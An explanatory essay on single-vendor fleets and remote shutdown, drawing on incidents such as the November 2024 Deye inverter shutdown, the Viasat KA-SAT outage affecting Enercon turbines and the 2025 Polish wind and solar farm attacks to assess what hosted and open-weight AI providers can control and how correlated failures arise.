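# Single-vendor fleets and remote shutdown: what solar and wind power incidents suggest about widely deployed AI models

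## How a vendor reaches every unit it has sold

Many products stay connected to their makers long after the sale. A solar inverter in a garage sends data to its manufacturer's servers, and a wind turbine sends data to a service firm's control room. A hosted AI model runs on computers that its provider or a cloud company controls, and customers reach it over the internet, so an office program built on one sends every question to those computers. The control channel is the connection a vendor or operator uses to monitor, update, configure or stop units remotely. A vendor's fleet is all the units, devices or customer deployments that run its product and that it can reach.

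One decision, mistake or attack at the vendor can reach every unit in a fleet at about the same time, so a fleet can fail in a way that unrelated machines cannot. Solar and wind power have had several public cases of this or something close to it, and AI services had their own in 2025 and 2026. How far the energy cases apply to AI depends largely on what the vendor can reach and what a unit can still do on its own.

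### Inverters and turbine controllers

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which flows one way, but the grid runs on alternating current, which reverses many times a second. An inverter converts direct current into alternating current. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Integration*, it rapidly switches the direction of the incoming current back and forth, and filters then smooth the result into the wave shape that the grid uses. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), almost 3 terawatts of solar capacity, which generates nearly 9% of the world's electricity, could not function without inverters.

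The inverter is also the installation's computer. It monitors performance, coordinates with batteries and car chargers, and stores the settings that determine when the system disconnects from the grid. The European standards require an inverter to disconnect if the grid's frequency leaves the band from 47.5 to 51.5 hertz, or if the voltage stays outside 85% to 110% of its nominal value for an extended period. An installer at the device can change these settings, and so can someone with remote access.

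In a wind turbine, the corresponding part is the controller. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How a Wind Turbine Works*, it starts the machine at wind speeds of about 7 to 11 miles per hour and shuts it off above 55 to 65 to prevent damage. Related systems turn the turbine to face the wind and slow the rotor by changing the angle of the blades. A sensor on the turbine itself measures the wind.

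Manufacturers want a connection to all this equipment for mostly routine reasons, such as detecting faults, fixing security holes, adding features and avoiding site visits. In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, Enphase worked with the local utility to reprogram about 800,000 of its microinverters (small inverters that sit on individual panels) on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in a single day. IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* reports that the company's cloud systems already exchanged data with each device every five minutes, so Enphase only had to send new parameters. Enphase estimated that this saved tens of millions of dollars compared with sending staff to change the settings by hand.

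Even more parties connect remotely to wind farms. Vendors, operators, maintenance companies and utilities all require remote connections, according to Idaho National Laboratory findings in the U.S. Department of Energy's *WETO-Funded Research Focuses on Reducing Cybersecurity Threats to Nation's Wind Fleet* (2023), and offshore the alternative is a difficult and expensive trip to the turbine. Some parties have more control than others. In one Danish system described by State of Green, which promotes the country's green industry, the owner follows production on a phone, while manufacturers and service firms can also start, stop, reset and turn the turbine and set its parameters.

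Who should hold those powers has become a political question. Henrik Andersen, chief executive of the Danish turbine maker Vestas, argued in MarineLink's *Vestas CEO Calls For EU Crackdown on Chinese Software* (2026) that energy assets last 30 to 50 years and that Europe must be able to control them itself. He wants the European Union to treat control systems and software separately from its rules on where the other parts come from. Vestas competes with the Chinese manufacturers that such rules would keep out, but the distinction is sensible because a foreign-made tower, unlike control software, cannot receive instructions.

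### From a rooftop to the maker's server

In an ordinary house with rooftop solar panels, an inverter on the garage wall converts direct current from the panels according to settings that the installer entered with a laptop or on the device's own screen. At this point control is local. Someone in the garage can stop or reconfigure the inverter, and it disconnects if the grid's voltage or frequency leaves the permitted range.

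A home inverter connects to the internet through the family's router or a SIM card. Owners can disconnect it, but few seem to, even though it can run entirely under local control and will normally keep working. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association SolarPower Europe, is the most detailed public account of these arrangements. It assumes that 70% of small systems are online and estimates that the true share is above 90%, but neither figure is a measurement. Some manufacturers limit the warranty on inverters that stay offline, which is one reason to think the share is high.

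The router sends the data to the manufacturer's cloud service, where most of the control over the system lies. The manufacturer typically has the highest level of access and can replace the firmware (the software built into the device), change the configuration and send control commands. Other users connect through the same service, with access levels set by the manufacturer. The installer uses a web portal to diagnose faults. An aggregator, a company that pools many small systems and sells their combined flexibility, adjusts their output. A smart-home app may have full access, while the owner often gets little more than a live chart on a phone. The local grid operator usually has no direct connection to a system of this size, although a recent German law will require installations as small as 100 kilowatts to be remotely controllable.

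In solar farms above about 1,000 kilowatts, the manufacturer usually loses direct remote access once the plant is running, and the operator's own control system checks the commands that go in and out. The manufacturer still supplies the firmware. In *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, Abnett, Twidale and Chestney quote Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, making a claim common in the European debate, that every manufacturer has internet access to its inverters. This is nearly true of rooftop systems but too strong for large plants. The more than 200 gigawatts of Chinese-made inverters in Europe's grid include both.

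DNV's analysis assumes that any party with remote access can start and stop the inverter, change set points, upload configurations and install software. Many brands limit which of these things each party can do. DNV assumed this worst case because no regulation requires such limits and its assessors often found them missing.

### From an application to a hosted model

Suppose an insurer's claims software uses a hosted AI model to summarise letters. The software assembles a request containing the letter, an instruction, the name of the model to use and a key, which is a string of characters that identifies the insurer's account. At this stage the insurer is in control, because its programmers can rewrite the instruction, name a different model or switch the feature off.

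The request then goes to the provider, which runs several checks on it. *HTTP errors*, a list of error codes for developers from the AI company Anthropic, shows roughly where it can fail. The key may be invalid, the account may lack permission or have a payment problem, the customer may have hit a usage limit, or the provider may not find what was requested. Most of these failures affect one customer, but if the provider has taken a model off its servers, requests for that model fail for every customer.

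Once a request passes the checks, the model runs on the provider's machines, where an internal error, a timeout or overload can still prevent an answer. The provider also chooses which version of the model answers and which safety filters apply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what the provider of a hosted model can do after release: update the filters, revoke access, monitor usage, or shut the system down entirely.

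Some customers buy access to a model from a company other than its maker. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells access to several makers' models through a service named Bedrock. The models run inside AWS, in accounts that their makers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the model maker's, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A maker that wanted to stop its model on Bedrock would therefore presumably need AWS to act, and AWS could cut off a customer to whom the maker had no objection.

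Both chains run from a customer to a vendor's server, but the work happens at opposite ends. The inverter does its work in the garage, so it keeps running if someone unplugs the network cable. Unplugging the cable at the insurer would stop the summaries, because the provider's computers produce them.

The developer of an open-weight model has no control channel, because it publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and customers download them and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release the company can neither add safeguards against determined attackers nor revoke their access. Nobody can roll back all the existing copies or make sure that each one receives a safety update, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats as a risk of open release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose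 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adds that developers whose weights leak also cannot shut down what others build. This lack of control appeals to customers who worry that a vendor could shut down their model, but it protects them only if they run the model themselves. If they rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company has the control that a vendor has over any hosted model.

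### Four mechanisms behind "kill switch"

"Kill switch" is the popular name for remote shutdown, which means stopping units from a distance or through a built-in check for the vendor's permission. The same name covers mechanisms that need different defences.

The simplest way to shut down a unit remotely is to send it a stop command, which anyone with access can do. A start command normally restarts the unit. Turbine service firms send these commands as routine work.

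A licence or region check can stop a unit without anyone sending a command at the time. The maker builds in a test of whether the unit has permission to run, or to run in a particular country, and the unit stops if the test fails. Such a check is at issue in the case of the Deye inverters that stopped working in November 2024. Hosted models have a near equivalent in key and permission checks, but these run on the provider's computers at every request.

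A vendor can use a software update to change what a unit does from then on. SolarPower Europe wants limits on both direct commands and "delayed control" through updates. The delay is a good reason to distinguish the two, because an update can arrive in March and take effect in June, and a rule that blocks only stop commands would allow it.

The remaining mechanism is the loss of a service that the unit needs, which can happen without anyone sending the unit anything. For customers, the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a loss of this kind.

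Disconnecting a unit from the internet blocks stop commands and future updates, but leaves in place whatever the last update installed. A licence check that runs inside the device may continue, while one that has to contact the maker's server may fail. Disconnecting a unit that cannot work without the vendor's service shuts it down.

### Why many units fail together

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each unit failed independently. The average failure rate is a poor guide to this. Suppose that 1,000 inverters each have an independent 1% chance of being down on any given day. About ten will be down on a typical day, and there will almost never be more than thirty. If a vendor's mistake also stops all 1,000 on one day in a thousand, the average number down rises only from ten to about eleven, but the whole fleet is out roughly once in three years.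 The mistake is a common cause, meaning one event or fault that makes many units fail together.

Sometimes the common cause is a control channel held by one party. In one day, Enphase's Hawaiian update reached roughly 60% of Oahu's small-scale solar capacity. That was up to 140 megawatts, nearly the output of the state's largest conventional power plant. The new settings were an improvement, but bad settings could have been sent over the same link just as fast.

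The update fixed a flaw that the units shared. Standards had required solar systems to shut down at the first sign of substandard voltage or frequency. That is harmless in one house, but on an island where 12% of residential customers had rooftop solar, a tree falling on a power line could trip a great many systems at once and deepen the disturbance. This could happen without anyone sending a command, and because the rule came from a standard, the problem was not confined to one maker. Shared flaws are the usual worry about a monoculture, the reliance of many users on the same product, component or model. Moving to open weights does not remove them, because 10,000 downloaded copies of a model have the same defects, and no vendor can patch them all.

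Units can also depend on the same outside system. Traditional inverters are "grid-following", meaning they need a signal from the grid to time their output, and European standards require them to disconnect during a power cut. When a street loses power, all its grid-following inverters stop together, regardless of who made them or who can control them remotely.

Real cases mix these sources. In October 2026, *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Jakkaru had found a flaw in the cloud platform of Sungrow, one of the world's largest inverter makers. Owners, installers and Sungrow all use the platform. The flaw would have let an outsider start, stop or update about 470,000 installations in Europe. Sungrow ran separate servers for four regions of the world, but the flaw affected all four because it was in the platform's logic. The company fixed it within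 a day and told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that, according to its internal findings, nobody else had exploited it. The case shows how many installations one flaw can expose to an outsider, but it is not evidence that anyone shut them down.

### Lost sight, lost control, lost output

"Offline" is ambiguous when applied to a power plant. The U.S. Department of Energy's article on wind research lists consequences of an attack, including reduced generation, lost communication between turbines and their operators, and turbines that stop working entirely. News reports often don't distinguish between these.

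An owner whose phone app goes blank has lost sight of the inverter, which is probably still producing electricity. An operator who can no longer send commands to a turbine has lost control of it. The turbine's own controller can still start it in a light wind and shut it down in a storm, but the operator cannot reduce its output remotely when the grid has too much power. Somebody else can also take control, and the operator's screens may still look normal for a while. Lost output means that the electricity stops, which can happen even when the owner has both sight and control. After an ordinary stop command, for example, the app shows a healthy inverter producing nothing. Only lost output takes power off the grid immediately, so the number of turbines a company can no longer reach does not show how many have stopped.

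A customer using a hosted model loses its output as soon as the connection drops. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or control a copy once a customer has downloaded it to their own machine, and that copy keeps producing output for as long as the customer keeps the machine running.

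## The Deye inverter shutdown of November 2024

On 15 November 2024, some home inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working and displayed a notice that the unit was not allowed in the country. Nobody has produced evidence of hacking, and the hardware was apparently fine. The notice concerned where distributors may sell Deye's products, which is a matter between Deye and its distributors, but the owners lost their electricity.

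Journalists and politicians often cite the case as proof that a vendor can shut down equipment it has already sold. The message is well documented, and owners in several countries reported that their units had stopped working. The number of units that stopped, the exact way they were stopped and who made the decision are not public.

### One factory, two brands

Sol-Ark, a Texas company, sells hybrid inverters made by Deye. These inverters manage a house's battery as well as its solar panels. In a forum post from about 2020, Tom Brennan, then Sol-Ark's chief technology officer, wrote that his engineers had designed the product and that Deye's own hybrid inverter was a copy of it. Sol-Ark had agreed to let Deye sell that version in other countries, and Sol-Ark's units cost more. ImportGenius's trade database page *Ningbo Deye Inverter Technology* links Sol-Ark to roughly 200 shipments from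 Deye's inverter business.

Traders had an incentive to import the cheaper of two closely related products. According to the blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, Sol-Ark had held the exclusive right to sell the inverters in the United States since 2018, but several companies sold Deye-branded units there.

Sol-Ark had already sued two companies, Second Sun USA and Atlas Energy Solutions, in January 2022 for interfering with its contract. When the case ended, Sol-Ark (2023) announced that both had agreed to buy such products only from Sol-Ark for as long as its exclusive agreement lasted. The announcement refers to "our contract manufacturer" without naming Deye, and the other terms are confidential.

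Installers disagreed about what to call the imported units. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, an Ohio installer who posts as solarken first described them as counterfeits. Others on the forum replied that they were grey-market goods, meaning genuine Deye inverters that someone had brought into a country where only Sol-Ark could sell them. That didn't fully settle the matter, because some owners said they had bought Sol-Ark-branded units from American distributors. The installer worried that these might have come off the same production line in the same packaging as authorized units, which would have made it hard for buyers to tell the difference. The owners whose inverters stopped were probably not the ones who broke the distribution agreement.

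### The message and the dead units

Shellenberger (2025), in *China Can Cause Blackouts In US And Europe Through Solar Inverter Technology*, quotes the text on the screen: "This inverter is not allowed use at Pakistan/USA/UK", which was followed by a request to return to the supplier. A photograph of one screen also shows a contact for each of the three countries. Four days after the shutdown, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which develop competing inverters, said the messages referred to exclusivity agreements.

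Many accounts place the shutdown in Britain and Pakistan, probably because the on-screen message named those countries. Shellenberger, for example, writes that Deye shut down systems in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, but neither that article nor the others that repeat the list cite an owner in Britain or Pakistan whose inverter stopped working. Owners' reports come from the United States, Puerto Rico, Canada, Panama and Costa Rica. The message did not name Canada, Panama or Costa Rica, so its list is a poor guide to where units failed.

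The most detailed report is a comment under *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* by a German with a property in Costa Rica. The owner had the European version of the inverter, and its shutdown left them without power, running water, a working toilet or hot meals for 16 days. A Deye employee answered one request for help by saying that he was on a business trip. Deye eventually supplied a code that unlocked the inverter. The owner then found different firmware on it and needed Deye's support again to install the latest version. This time Deye helped quickly.

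This account comes from a single anonymous comment that nobody appears to have checked. But it is specific, and the part about the code is hard to explain as an ordinary breakdown. It also suggests how much the consequences depend on the house. Where a hybrid inverter supplies everything, the owner can lose the water pump along with the lights, while a house with a working grid connection may lose only its solar power and its backup.

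### Deye and Sol-Ark explain

In comments to the German technology site heise online, published in *Photovoltaics*, Deye acknowledged only that "a few inverters have displayed a pop-up message", all of them in the United States. It denied having controlled the devices remotely and said there was no evidence that anyone had done so maliciously through its cloud services. According to Deye, the inverters regularly check their own authorisation, and the warning appears "without human interaction" when a check fails.

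Deye said the purpose was safety, because inverters without certification from UL, an American safety-testing organisation, could be dangerous. Its contracts forbid distributors to sell uncertified products in the United States. Deye also said it could not support the affected owners because it does not sell inverters under its own name there, but it advised them to contact their seller or Deye itself to obtain approval.

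Deye's explanation is partly reasonable, since an inverter that does not meet local standards can be a hazard and a manufacturer may want to keep it off the market. But UL certification is an American requirement, so it does not explain why the message also named Britain and Pakistan, or why a unit in Costa Rica stopped working. The list looks much more like a set of sales territories. The remedy also fits the safety explanation badly, because a code can unlock an uncertified inverter without making it any safer. Deye said other regions were unaffected, which conflicts with the reports from Canada and Central America. It also mentioned a pop-up message but not the owners' complaint that their inverters no longer worked.

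Sol-Ark told heise online that it had done nothing wrong and had no control over Deye's actions. It objected to the message, which gave owners the impression that Sol-Ark could provide warranty service on inverters it had never sold. It offered affected households a replacement at a reduced price from 15 November to the end of the year. Six months later, a Sol-Ark representative repeated to Reuters that the company had no control over Deye's actions and declined to discuss their relationship.

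Early reports that Sol-Ark's own inverters had also stopped seem to have been wrong. Much of the first coverage relied on an article on solarboi.com, whose writer sent the blog a correction. It said that the shutdown had affected no genuine Sol-Ark inverters and that there was no sign Deye could disable them, though Sol-Ark itself probably could. The blog post still ends by arguing that Deye can bypass Sol-Ark's platform, which does not follow if Sol-Ark had never managed any of the affected units.

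It is also unclear whose interests the shutdown served. Reuters' sources said the incident led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, while a US congressional commission said the shutdown happened during a contract dispute. The lawsuit that Sol-Ark is known to have brought was against importers, and a message that directed American owners to Sol-Ark looks more like an attempt to enforce Sol-Ark's exclusive rights than to harm the company. No public evidence shows that Sol-Ark asked for the shutdown.

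### From "a few" to "thousands"

Deye is the only party known to be able to count the affected inverters, and it has an interest in a low number. thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025) reproduces a May 2025 Reuters article in which three people said that someone had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere "from China". Reuters could not determine how many inverters were disabled or whether the shutdown had disturbed any grid. The US Department of Energy declined to comment, and Deye did not reply. Later that year, The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say* (2025) put the number at "several" devices in the United States, citing a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

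Other accounts are far less cautious. An article in Just Security says the manufacturer disabled devices "nationwide". *Solar inverter security*, a blog post by comfortlife.market, a retailer that sells other brands of inverter, says thousands of owners in the United States, Britain and Pakistan woke up without electricity after a Chinese server sent a single batch of commands. The retailer gives no source for the number or the commands, and none of the earlier accounts contains such a figure or the data to calculate one.

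The shutdown could still have disabled thousands of inverters. Nobody has published an estimate of how many Deye-branded units reached the United States through unofficial sellers, and their buyers may not have complained in public. The available evidence consists of individual complaints from several countries, which could come from a few dozen disabled inverters or from many more. If tens of thousands of homes had lost power on one morning, local news would probably have reported it.

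Shellenberger also exaggerates how Deye reached the inverters, writing that they contained remote-controlled cellular radios. The claim appears to combine two separate stories from the same Reuters article. Two anonymous sources had told Reuters that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, some of them cellular radios, in Chinese inverters and batteries. The sources refused to name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and Reuters did not connect the discovery with Deye. In ESS News' *Industry insiders call for more details about Reuters report* (2025), Garikoitz Sarriegi of the solar consultancy Kiwa PI Berlin advised readers to be skeptical of even the original claim. Deye didn't need a hidden radio to reach inverters that their owners had connected to the internet.

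These differences affect how strongly the case supports import restrictions such as the American one described in Orrick's *U.S. FCC Bans Import of Foreign-Made Power Inverters* (2026). The public record is good evidence that a vendor's permission system can stop customers' equipment in several countries at about the same time, but it contains no evidence that the November shutdown affected any power grid.

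### Is an automatic check a remote shutdown?

If Deye's account of the mechanism is accurate, something must have changed to make the affected inverters fail a routine check, because they had been running until mid-November. Deye may have altered a list on its servers, sent out firmware with a stricter test, or built a date into the firmware long before. The check could also have malfunctioned, but that would not explain why the message matched Deye's distribution deals so closely. Unless it did malfunction, somebody at Deye made a decision and the inverters carried it out later, so "without human interaction" is true only of the last step.

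Outsiders have a few clues about which of these happened. The Ohio installer had heard that "some kind of firmware update" disabled the units, and the owner in Costa Rica found unfamiliar firmware after unlocking the inverter. A reader of *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* guessed that Deye had generated a shutdown signal from serial numbers and sales lists. The blogger understood from Sol-Ark's statement that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the check either needed to contact a server or arrived in an update, which still leaves several possibilities that only Deye's records could settle.

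Even by Deye's account, a permission check shut the inverters down remotely. Deye can truthfully say that no one sent a stop command and still be responsible for the shutdown. An investigator who searched the company's logs for such a command might find nothing.

It makes very little difference to the owner whether an automatic check or an employee withheld permission. Either way, the house has no solar power even though the panels and battery are intact, and only the vendor can provide the code. The water in Costa Rica would have stayed off in both cases. An automatic check may even be worse for people the vendor never meant to target, because it applies its rule to every unit it covers and nobody has to review individual cases before the power goes off. The shutdown of a German owner's European inverter, in a country that the message didn't mention, may have been a mistake of this kind.

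Sarriegi told ESS News that Spanish inverter makers can also stop units remotely, for security reasons and "always with the client's permission", and expected any other European manufacturer to say the same. Nobody has suggested that Deye asked the owners. So the terms on which a vendor may use its access matter at least as much as the access itself.

Deye's competitors EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek saw an opportunity and promised that they had not installed and would not install unauthorised code to disable hardware "sold through our channels". The commitment is welcome, but a company could keep it and still disable grey-market units, and Deye had not sold the disabled American units through its authorised channel either.

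### When an update stops working equipment

German owners of Deye equipment had a related experience around the turn of 2025, which began with a manufacturing fault. Many Germans have balcony solar systems, one or two panels with a small inverter that plugs into the household supply. German rules require a safety relay, a switch that disconnects the system from the grid. According to Consumer Action Taskforce's *Deye*, a page on a consumer wiki, Deye submitted inverters with the relay for certification and then left it out of some production runs. A group of YouTubers exposed this in July 2023, and by one estimate it affected up to a quarter of Germany's balcony systems. The federal network regulator thought owners should disconnect the inverters for the time being. Deye passed this on to its customers and offered them a free external box containing the missing relay.

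Not all owners installed the relay box. Deye issued firmware that kept inverters from feeding power into the grid without it, and in response some owners blocked the addresses of Deye's update servers in their routers. An automatic update then began to arrive from other addresses. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that the update reached systems whose owners had tried to block it, and that those without a relay box stopped producing power. Owners could restore production by connecting the box, though in some cases the power returned only the next day.

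The update seems to have done what Deye intended, though people sometimes describe it as a blunder. The mistake was the missing relay, and the update enforced the correction. The owners were much better off than those in the November shutdown, because the rule came from a published safety standard, the remedy was a free part they could install themselves, and it was winter, when a balcony system produces very little. The episode does show that blocking a few addresses is a weak defence if the inverter stays online.

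Deye has also had updates that failed. *Deye COMM Error After Firmware Update* (2026), an owner's April post on a solar forum, describes one. After Deye sent new firmware to an 8-kilowatt inverter, the inverter showed a communication error and would not recover, even when the owner switched off the panels, the grid supply and the battery. Deye's support staff eventually resolved the problem. The fault affected one known unit, but the same bad file sent to every inverter of that model would have been a common cause of failure.

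Much the same thing happened to users of the American security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024. Its software protects Windows computers against intruders and downloads frequent updates to recognise new threats. A defect in one update made Windows crash, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included those of airlines, hospitals and banks. A reader commented on thinc.blog that a trusted supplier can do as much damage through sloppy work as a hostile one can on purpose.

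CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed did not stay on long enough to receive the corrected version. Technicians had to start them in recovery mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time and after looking up an encryption key. Microsoft released a tool to speed up the work. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again. Delta Air Lines, one of the worst-hit customers, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

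The number of affected machines is therefore not enough to predict how long an outage will last. CrowdStrike wanted all its customers running again and knew the remedy the same morning, but the update had broken the connection it would normally have used to deliver a repair. In Costa Rica, the owner only had to type in a code, but waited 16 days for Deye to provide it.

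## Attacks on the control systems of wind and solar farms

Deye's inverters and the computers running CrowdStrike's software failed because of their vendors' actions. Outsiders have also attacked wind and solar companies, and the best-known public cases go back to 2019. In most of these cases, operators lost contact with machines that kept producing electricity.

### sPower, March 2019

On 5 March 2019, the American company sPower repeatedly lost contact with its power plants. E&E News' *First-of-a-kind U.S. grid cyberattack hit wind, solar*, based on documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, counts a dozen wind and solar farms with a combined capacity of 500 megawatts. They were in California, Utah and Wyoming, according to Utility Dive. Each site lost contact only once, for about five minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Utah renewables company was hit by rare cyberattack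 in March*. The whole episode lasted ten hours, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the grid's reliability regulator, as cited in the law firm Crowell's *NERC Issues “Lesson Learned” From a Cyberattack on an Electricity Control Center* (2019).

The attack exploited a publicly known weakness in the sites' firewalls, which all came from the same maker, and made them restart. A farm with only one firewall lost contact until the firewall restarted, and did not need a technician to recover. Some sites had a second firewall that took over during the restart, and they never lost contact, according to NERC's findings, which SecureWorld reproduces.

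No farm stopped generating. People often call the case the first cyberattack to disrupt the American power industry. That is true under the Department of Energy's definition, which includes disruptions to communications. The attackers may not have known that the firewalls belonged to power plants.

### The satellite link to 5,800 Enercon turbines

A much larger loss of contact happened on the morning of 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The German turbine maker Enercon monitored many of its turbines through KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. When the network failed, Enercon largely lost remote access to 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to its first statement, which Evwind published.

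Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* explains that intruders reached the system that manages the network and used its legitimate commands to overwrite data on tens of thousands of modems, which could then no longer connect. Most of those outside Ukraine dropped off within about 45 minutes. All the affected modems were on one part of the network, which was intended mainly for household broadband but which 11 gigawatts of wind power also relied on. Viasat's government customers on the same satellite kept their service.

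This is the clearest public case of attackers turning a control channel against a whole fleet, although the fleet consisted of modems and the channel did not belong to Enercon. Viasat had bought the business from the satellite operator Eutelsat the year before, but a Eutelsat subsidiary still ran that part of the network under a transitional agreement. Several contracts therefore separated the owner of a wind farm from the weak point.

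The turbines stayed in automatic mode and kept generating. Enercon's service staff could no longer reset a turbine remotely after a fault, so a team had to drive to it. Grid operators still had full access through other links and could reduce a farm's output if the grid had too much power. This is Enercon's own account, but it is easy to believe, since grid operators across Europe would have noticed a sudden loss of 11 gigawatts.

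Nobody had taken control of a turbine, but some of the coverage gave a different impression. Reuters reported in a headline that the outage had knocked out thousands of turbines, and Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* suggests a hijacking. According to the Windfair article, 677 wind farms were back in contact on 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack, and 618 were not.

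By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 1,217 farms and over 95% of the turbines, according to the press release in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Enercon said its crews worked around the clock, and between the two dates they restored about 19 farms a day.

Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but restoring the modems took longer. Viasat said that a factory reset could fully restore them, and it repaired some over the air. But a modem that cannot join the network cannot receive a repair through it, and CrowdStrike's customers had the same problem two years later. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the time it published its account. Enercon had secured a large stock of modems for its customers and moved other farms to mobile phone links. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite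 cyber attack* (2022) reports that many of the farms had no backup connection. Enercon started putting together retrofit kits to sell to those farms so that they could add a backup.

On 10 May 2022, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formally blamed Russia for the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre accredited by NATO, records official statements that the purpose was to disrupt communications in Ukraine, where the military used the network. Russia denies carrying out offensive cyber operations. Enercon called its losses collateral damage, which seems right, since the attackers probably had no interest in German wind power. A fleet can evidently lose its control channel when an attacker targets another customer of the same supplier.

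### Nordex and Deutsche Windtechnik cut their own links

Mellor (2022), in *Germany is trying to transition away from Russian fuel*, lists Enercon among three German wind companies that hackers had targeted since Russia invaded Ukraine. "Targeted" describes the other two companies more accurately than it describes Enercon. Nordex, another turbine maker, reported an attack on 2 April 2022, and Deutsche Windtechnik, which maintains turbines, identified one on 11 April.

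The attacks on Nordex and Deutsche Windtechnik both hit the companies' own computer systems, and both companies responded by disconnecting from the turbines they look after. Conti, a criminal group that encrypted companies' files and demanded payment, claimed responsibility for the Nordex attack. Nordex said that its turbines kept running without restrictions and that the farms could still communicate with grid operators. The Wall Street Journal reported that Deutsche Windtechnik's precaution left about 2,000 turbines in Germany without remote control for about a day.

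The turbines in these cases shared a service company. The loss of contact was a defensive measure, and it carried little risk because a turbine can run by itself for a day. Reconnecting Deutsche Windtechnik's turbines was also quick compared with Enercon's eight weeks. Nothing at the turbines had been damaged, so the company could restore the links from the office once it trusted its own systems again.

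### Hijacked solar monitors in Japan

In May 2024, the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that attackers had taken over about 800 remote monitoring devices at solar installations. Contec, a manufacturer in Osaka, had made all of them. The devices measure a plant's output and send the figures to its operator. The attackers used some of them to hide their own location while stealing money from bank accounts.

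The attackers did not need the solar plants to stop, and probably preferred that nothing unusual happened at them, because a technician would investigate a monitor that stopped reporting. No loss of power was publicly reported. Contec's remedy was a software update, and nobody has published how long it took to reach all the hijacked devices. An attacker can compromise many units without causing an outage if the attacker's purpose depends on the units working normally.

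### Thirty Polish farms on 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms, attacks intended to cause damage hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's three national computer emergency teams, published the main account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later. It attributes all the attacks to the same attacker and compares them to arson.

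A wind or solar farm of this kind feeds its electricity into a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage before the power enters the regional grid. The substation is usually unstaffed, so the regional grid operator monitors and controls the connection through a remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer that reports measurements and passes on commands. The attackers disabled these units by corrupting or deleting their software. The grid operators could then no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity, which does not require these units.

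The attackers also damaged other equipment, including converters that link older devices to the network and, at some sites, the computers that display the substation's condition. In two cases they disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. This is more worrying than a lost connection because relays are meant to prevent damage and injury. The attackers also changed settings on some devices simply to make them harder to recover.

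Phil Tonkin of Dragos, an American industrial security company that helped one of the victims, told SecurityWeek that there was a process for repairing the remote terminal units, but some were too badly damaged to restore on site (*ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*). CERT Polska's account of the farms gives no recovery time.

The farms' common weakness was that their owners had bought the same equipment and configured it the same way. They were not a fleet in the sense that Deye's inverters are, because no vendor's server was involved. Every affected site had the same make of firewall with poorly protected remote access, and much of the equipment behind it still had its factory settings. In Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*, Dragos says that when many sites have the same vulnerable firewall,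 "a single exploit becomes a system-wide compromise". According to CERT Polska, companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites.

Small differences between sites did help. Where a display computer had its own password instead of the common one, the attackers failed to get in and the computer survived. Having two brands of remote terminal unit helped less, since the attackers destroyed both kinds. Buying from two suppliers therefore adds very little diversity if the owner leaves both products in their factory state.

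It is unclear how much further the attackers could have gone. CERT Polska believes their access was enough to risk interrupting generation, but judged that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Dragos could not establish whether the attackers had tried to send commands to the generating equipment, because the sites had kept too few records. It thought the operation was opportunistic and rushed, and that the attackers would have had to prepare further at each site to do more.

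### The turbine that did stop

The large heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there from March 2025 onwards, but could not fully confirm that the intruders in the spring were the same people as those at the end of the year. On 29 December, the intruders tried to erase the plant's computers, but security software blocked them. ESET, which makes the software, counted three versions of the malicious program that day. The intruders apparently tried new versions because the earlier ones had failed.

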